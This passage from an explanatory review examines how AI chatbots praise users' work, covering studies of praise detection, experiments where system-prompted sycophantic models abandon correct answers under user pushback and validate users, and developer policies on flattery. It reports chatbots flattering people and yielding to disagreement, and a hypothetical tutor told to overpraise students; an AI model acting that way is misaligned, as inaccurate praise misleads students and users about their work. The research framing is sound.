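Some models already make such comparisons. In Agostini and Picasso's study of trainee teachers, Qwen2 72B's feedback to one group was that the learning objectives were clearer than in the previous lesson plan. The group could check this claim, unlike "excellent work". Specific praise can still mislead people if it covers only the best parts of their work.

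Praise for the process is harder for a chatbot to get right, because it often has only the finished essay and no record of how the student wrote it. If it praises her hard work on an essay she wrote in ten minutes, she will know that the praise was a guess. A maths tutoring program that records every step has better grounds for telling a student that he checked his work.

Researchers have built software that recognises different types of praise, but they designed it to train human tutors. In *Using Large Language Models to Provide Explanatory Feedback to Human Tutors*, Lin, Thomas and colleagues (2023) used 129 replies that 65 volunteer tutors had written during an online lesson on praise. The lesson taught that praise should be sincere, specific, immediate, authentic and focused on the learning process, but the software checked only for praise of effort and of outcomes. It scored 0.81 for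 recognising effort praise and 0.35 for outcome praise, on a measure where 1 is perfect.

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Automated Feedback Systems for Tutor Training in Low-Resource Scenarios*, improved on this by having GPT-4o write variations on 13 labelled replies until they had 520. They then trained GPT-3.5 to highlight the words that contained praise. For both effort and outcome praise, it did about as well as they roughly estimated an expert would. But they had only ten examples of person praise and needed five of them for testing, so it is unclear how reliably the software would detect person praise from a chatbot, such as telling a child that she is clever.

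The labels can also be superficial. *How Can I Improve?* (2024) counts "Keep going" as effort praise in one example, although the phrase doesn't evaluate anything. In *Leveraging LLMs to Assess Tutor Moves in Real-Life Dialogues*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2025) counted "great work" as praise for effort and "great job" as praise for the outcome, a difference that a twelve-year-old is unlikely to notice.

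Thomas and colleagues tested five AI models on transcripts of 50 real maths tutoring sessions. The models were 94% to 98% accurate at detecting whether a tutor had praised the student, and scored 83% to 89% for judging whether the praise focused on effort. The second set of scores is less impressive than it looks because the scoring system gave full marks for correctly finding no praise, and half marks for finding praise but misjudging its type. About 28 of the transcripts contained no praise, so a model that detected praise perfectly but always misjudged its type would still score 78%. If the published scores follow this system, as they appear to, the models judged the type correctly only about half the time. Two human experts agreed with each other in 78% of cases.

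Software from Vennemeyer and colleagues sorts the praise in chatbots' replies by type, and it agreed with human labels about as well as two human labellers agreed with each other. But recognising the type of praise doesn't establish whether the praise is true. Before such a tool could govern a chatbot's praise, it would need a reliable measure of the work's quality and, for process praise, a record of what the student did. Researchers would also have to show that changing the type of praise helps students. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) adds that teachers need explanations of the software's judgements so they can overrule bad ones.

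### A warm tone with accurate content

Naveed and Fain's study is the fullest comparison of how accuracy and sycophancy affect people's opinion of a chatbot. They tested GPT-5.4-mini with three different sets of instructions and also without any. The first set told it to prioritise accuracy, point out flaws and hold its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. The second, mildly sycophantic, told it to affirm the user's view before gently raising any concerns. The third, strongly sycophantic, told it never to say that the user was wrong.

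In automated tests, all four versions knew about as much, but they differed greatly in how they responded to pressure:

| | Accuracy first | No instructions | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to neutral exam questions | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Correct answers after a simulated user kept disagreeing | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Replies that validated the user | 50.1% | 78.4% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
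| Quarrels in which it cleared both sides of blame | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |

The 200 people who discussed policies with one of these versions rated the accuracy-first version 0.7 to 0.8 points less respectful than the other three on a five-point scale. They were also less satisfied with it, by 0.5 to 0.6 points, and trusted it about half a point less than the version without instructions. Naveed and Fain call this the "accuracy-approval gap".

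This doesn't mean that people preferred wrong answers, because the accuracy figures came from automated tests, while the ratings came from discussions of policies on which reasonable people disagree. The accuracy-first instructions also told the chatbot to be brief and skip unnecessary praise. People may have disliked its disagreement, its bluntness or the lack of compliments, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate these effects. They didn't test an equally accurate but warmer version.

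The sycophantic versions did not get significantly better ratings than the version without instructions, so developers may gain nothing by making a chatbot more flattering than it already is. Naveed and Fain didn't test whether developers could remove some of the existing flattery without lowering the ratings.

In the email experiment, the chatbot could comment on people's drafts but not rewrite them. Average scores rose by 0.34 points out of 5 with the accuracy-first version and by 0.24 to 0.32 with the others, and final quality did not differ significantly between versions. People added about 15 words with the accuracy-first version and 7 with the mildly sycophantic one. Blunter feedback evidently didn't stop people from revising, but they had to ask for feedback at least twice, so the experiment can't show whether it would have made them give up if they could.

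Other experiments suggest that a developer could keep a warm tone. In the study by Yang and colleagues, people who received harsh criticism felt more capable and thought the criticism was fairer when it ended with a positive summary. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a neutral tone did not weaken the effect of validation, which suggests that people responded more to the verdict than to the friendliness. Neither experiment tested accurate praise in a warm tone, but together they make it a reasonable choice.

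### Removing compliments

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) varied compliments separately from agreement. They had 224 Americans each discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots based on GPT-4o. Two gave supporters only the benefits and sceptics only the risks, while the other two gave everyone both sides. One chatbot in each pair was warm and complimentary, with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", and the other was neutral and professional.

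Afterwards, participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated whether its replies felt artificial or insincere and whether it seemed to be pretending in order to please them.

| | Presented both sides | Adapted to the person's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| With compliments | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Without compliments | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Adapting to the person's opinion made the chatbot seem less authentic when it also gave compliments and more authentic when it didn't. People who thought the chatbot was authentic also tended to trust it more, so Sun and Wang conclude that adaptation lowers trust in the first case and raises it in the second.

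Removing compliments could backfire if a chatbot still tells people only what supports their opinion, because the compliments may be what makes them suspicious. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* quotes Yuan Sun as saying that this subtler influence is "much harder to detect". A company that made its chatbot sound more professional without making it more balanced might even increase misplaced trust.

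The evidence for this is not strong. The overall pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the published margins of error suggest that neither the drop with compliments nor the rise without them was clear on its own. Sun and Wang also calculated the effect on trust indirectly, from the relationship between authenticity and trust, and they didn't randomly assign people to find a chatbot authentic.

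Participants barely noticed the difference in compliments. They rated the complimentary chatbots 4.97 out of 7 for qualities such as warmth and friendliness, and the neutral ones 4.81. Sun and Wang report that this difference was significant, but it is too small to be significant given their margins of error, so one of the figures may be wrong. Some of the compliments also expressed agreement, such as "You're absolutely right!", which would sound odd from a chatbot that then presented both sides.

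Compliments also helped by making the chatbot seem more like human company (4.10 compared with 3.56), and people who felt this trusted it more. That may be good if the chatbot deserves trust. Compliments seem less necessary for motivation, since Lipnevich and Smith found no benefit from a "computer's" compliment, and Hall and Hart's participants wrote more when a chatbot challenged them.

### Telling people about the source and the praise

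An "AI-generated feedback" label accurately identifies the source, but a student can't use it to judge whether the feedback is too kind. People found validation about as convincing under an AI label as under a human one, and warnings about sycophancy did not clearly weaken its effect.

Sun and Wang suggest that a chatbot should signal when it is adapting to a user's opinion and let the user adjust how much it does so. A chatbot tutor could similarly disclose how often it compliments students, for example with the notice "This tutor calls nine out of ten drafts excellent." This might help students discount the compliments, but the effect of such notices on chatbot users is still unknown.

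### What developers say about flattery

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode* quotes an early 2025 version, under which ChatGPT should be a firm sounding board "rather than a sponge that doles out praise". In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) still asks for a "trusted and firm sounding board" that is willing to disagree, and tells models not to mislead users by leaving out information that would materially change their understanding. A chatbot that praised an essay's opening and ignored a fatal flaw in its argument would seem to break that rule.

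Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the whole Model Spec. An AI grader judged that GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. These figures combine flattery with everything from dangerous requests to writing style, so they don't show how much the models flatter. GPT-5.4 often overpraised moral arguments in tests by Vennemeyer and colleagues, so a model can follow most of the Model Spec and still flatter people.

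In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to be tactful without being dishonest, to avoid sycophancy, and not to encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their real interest. To train newer models to follow this guidance, Anthropic had Claude write two replies to each of many invented conversations about relationships, and another copy of Claude graded the replies against the constitution.

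Anthropic also found sycophancy in 18% of real conversations about personal guidance where people pushed back, compared with 9% where they didn't. If the same happens with feedback on work, a student who argues with a bad review may get a better one without changing her essay.

When Google announced Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said the model was less sycophantic and gave insight instead of flattery. Independent tests have given conflicting results on how Gemini models compare with others.

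### Should users be able to choose flattery?

After withdrawing its overly flattering update to GPT-4o, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to weigh users' long-term satisfaction more heavily and to give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. There is a good case for more control, because people differ in what they want from a chatbot, and an adult who wants cheering on after a bad week can reasonably ask for it. Only a little over half of the people who tried all three of Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbots preferred the sycophantic one, so a single setting would disappoint many people.

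Supporters of encouragement can also point to beginners and people who underrate themselves. Vennemeyer and colleagues accept that children and people seeking emotional support may need different standards of praise. In research by Brummelman and colleagues, children with low self-esteem chose harder tasks after modest praise from a person, but this supports only modest praise. A student who thinks her good essay is bad needs someone to tell her it is good, which doesn't require flattery. Beginners may especially need accuracy because they are less able to spot bad advice, as novice programmers found in the study by Bo and colleagues.

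Critics argue that if companies train chatbots on users' approval, they will reward misleading praise. The accuracy-approval gap supports this worry, though it doesn't show that praise caused the higher ratings. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* cites Cheng and colleagues' finding that people trusted sycophantic replies more and were more likely to return for similar advice. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction may not solve the problem, because people who never learn that the praise was undeserved may stay satisfied.

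The two sides disagree less if users choose the tone of feedback but not the verdict. A student could ask for gentle feedback and still learn that her essay would fail. A request for praise regardless of quality is harder to handle. She would know that the compliments were no evidence about her essay, but they might still mislead her, judging by the flattered players in Fogg and Nass's guessing game.

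The Model Spec lets users override its honesty rule explicitly but not implicitly, so "Just tell me it's great" counts as a request for flattery, but "I really like this poem" doesn't. Naveed and Fain's tests suggest that models don't follow this distinction, since a remark like the second almost always made GPT-5.4-mini's feedback more positive.

Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can also override the rule, although OpenAI's usage policies may forbid them from misleading people. A tutoring company could therefore instruct the model to praise students generously to keep them subscribed, and the students might never know about the instruction.
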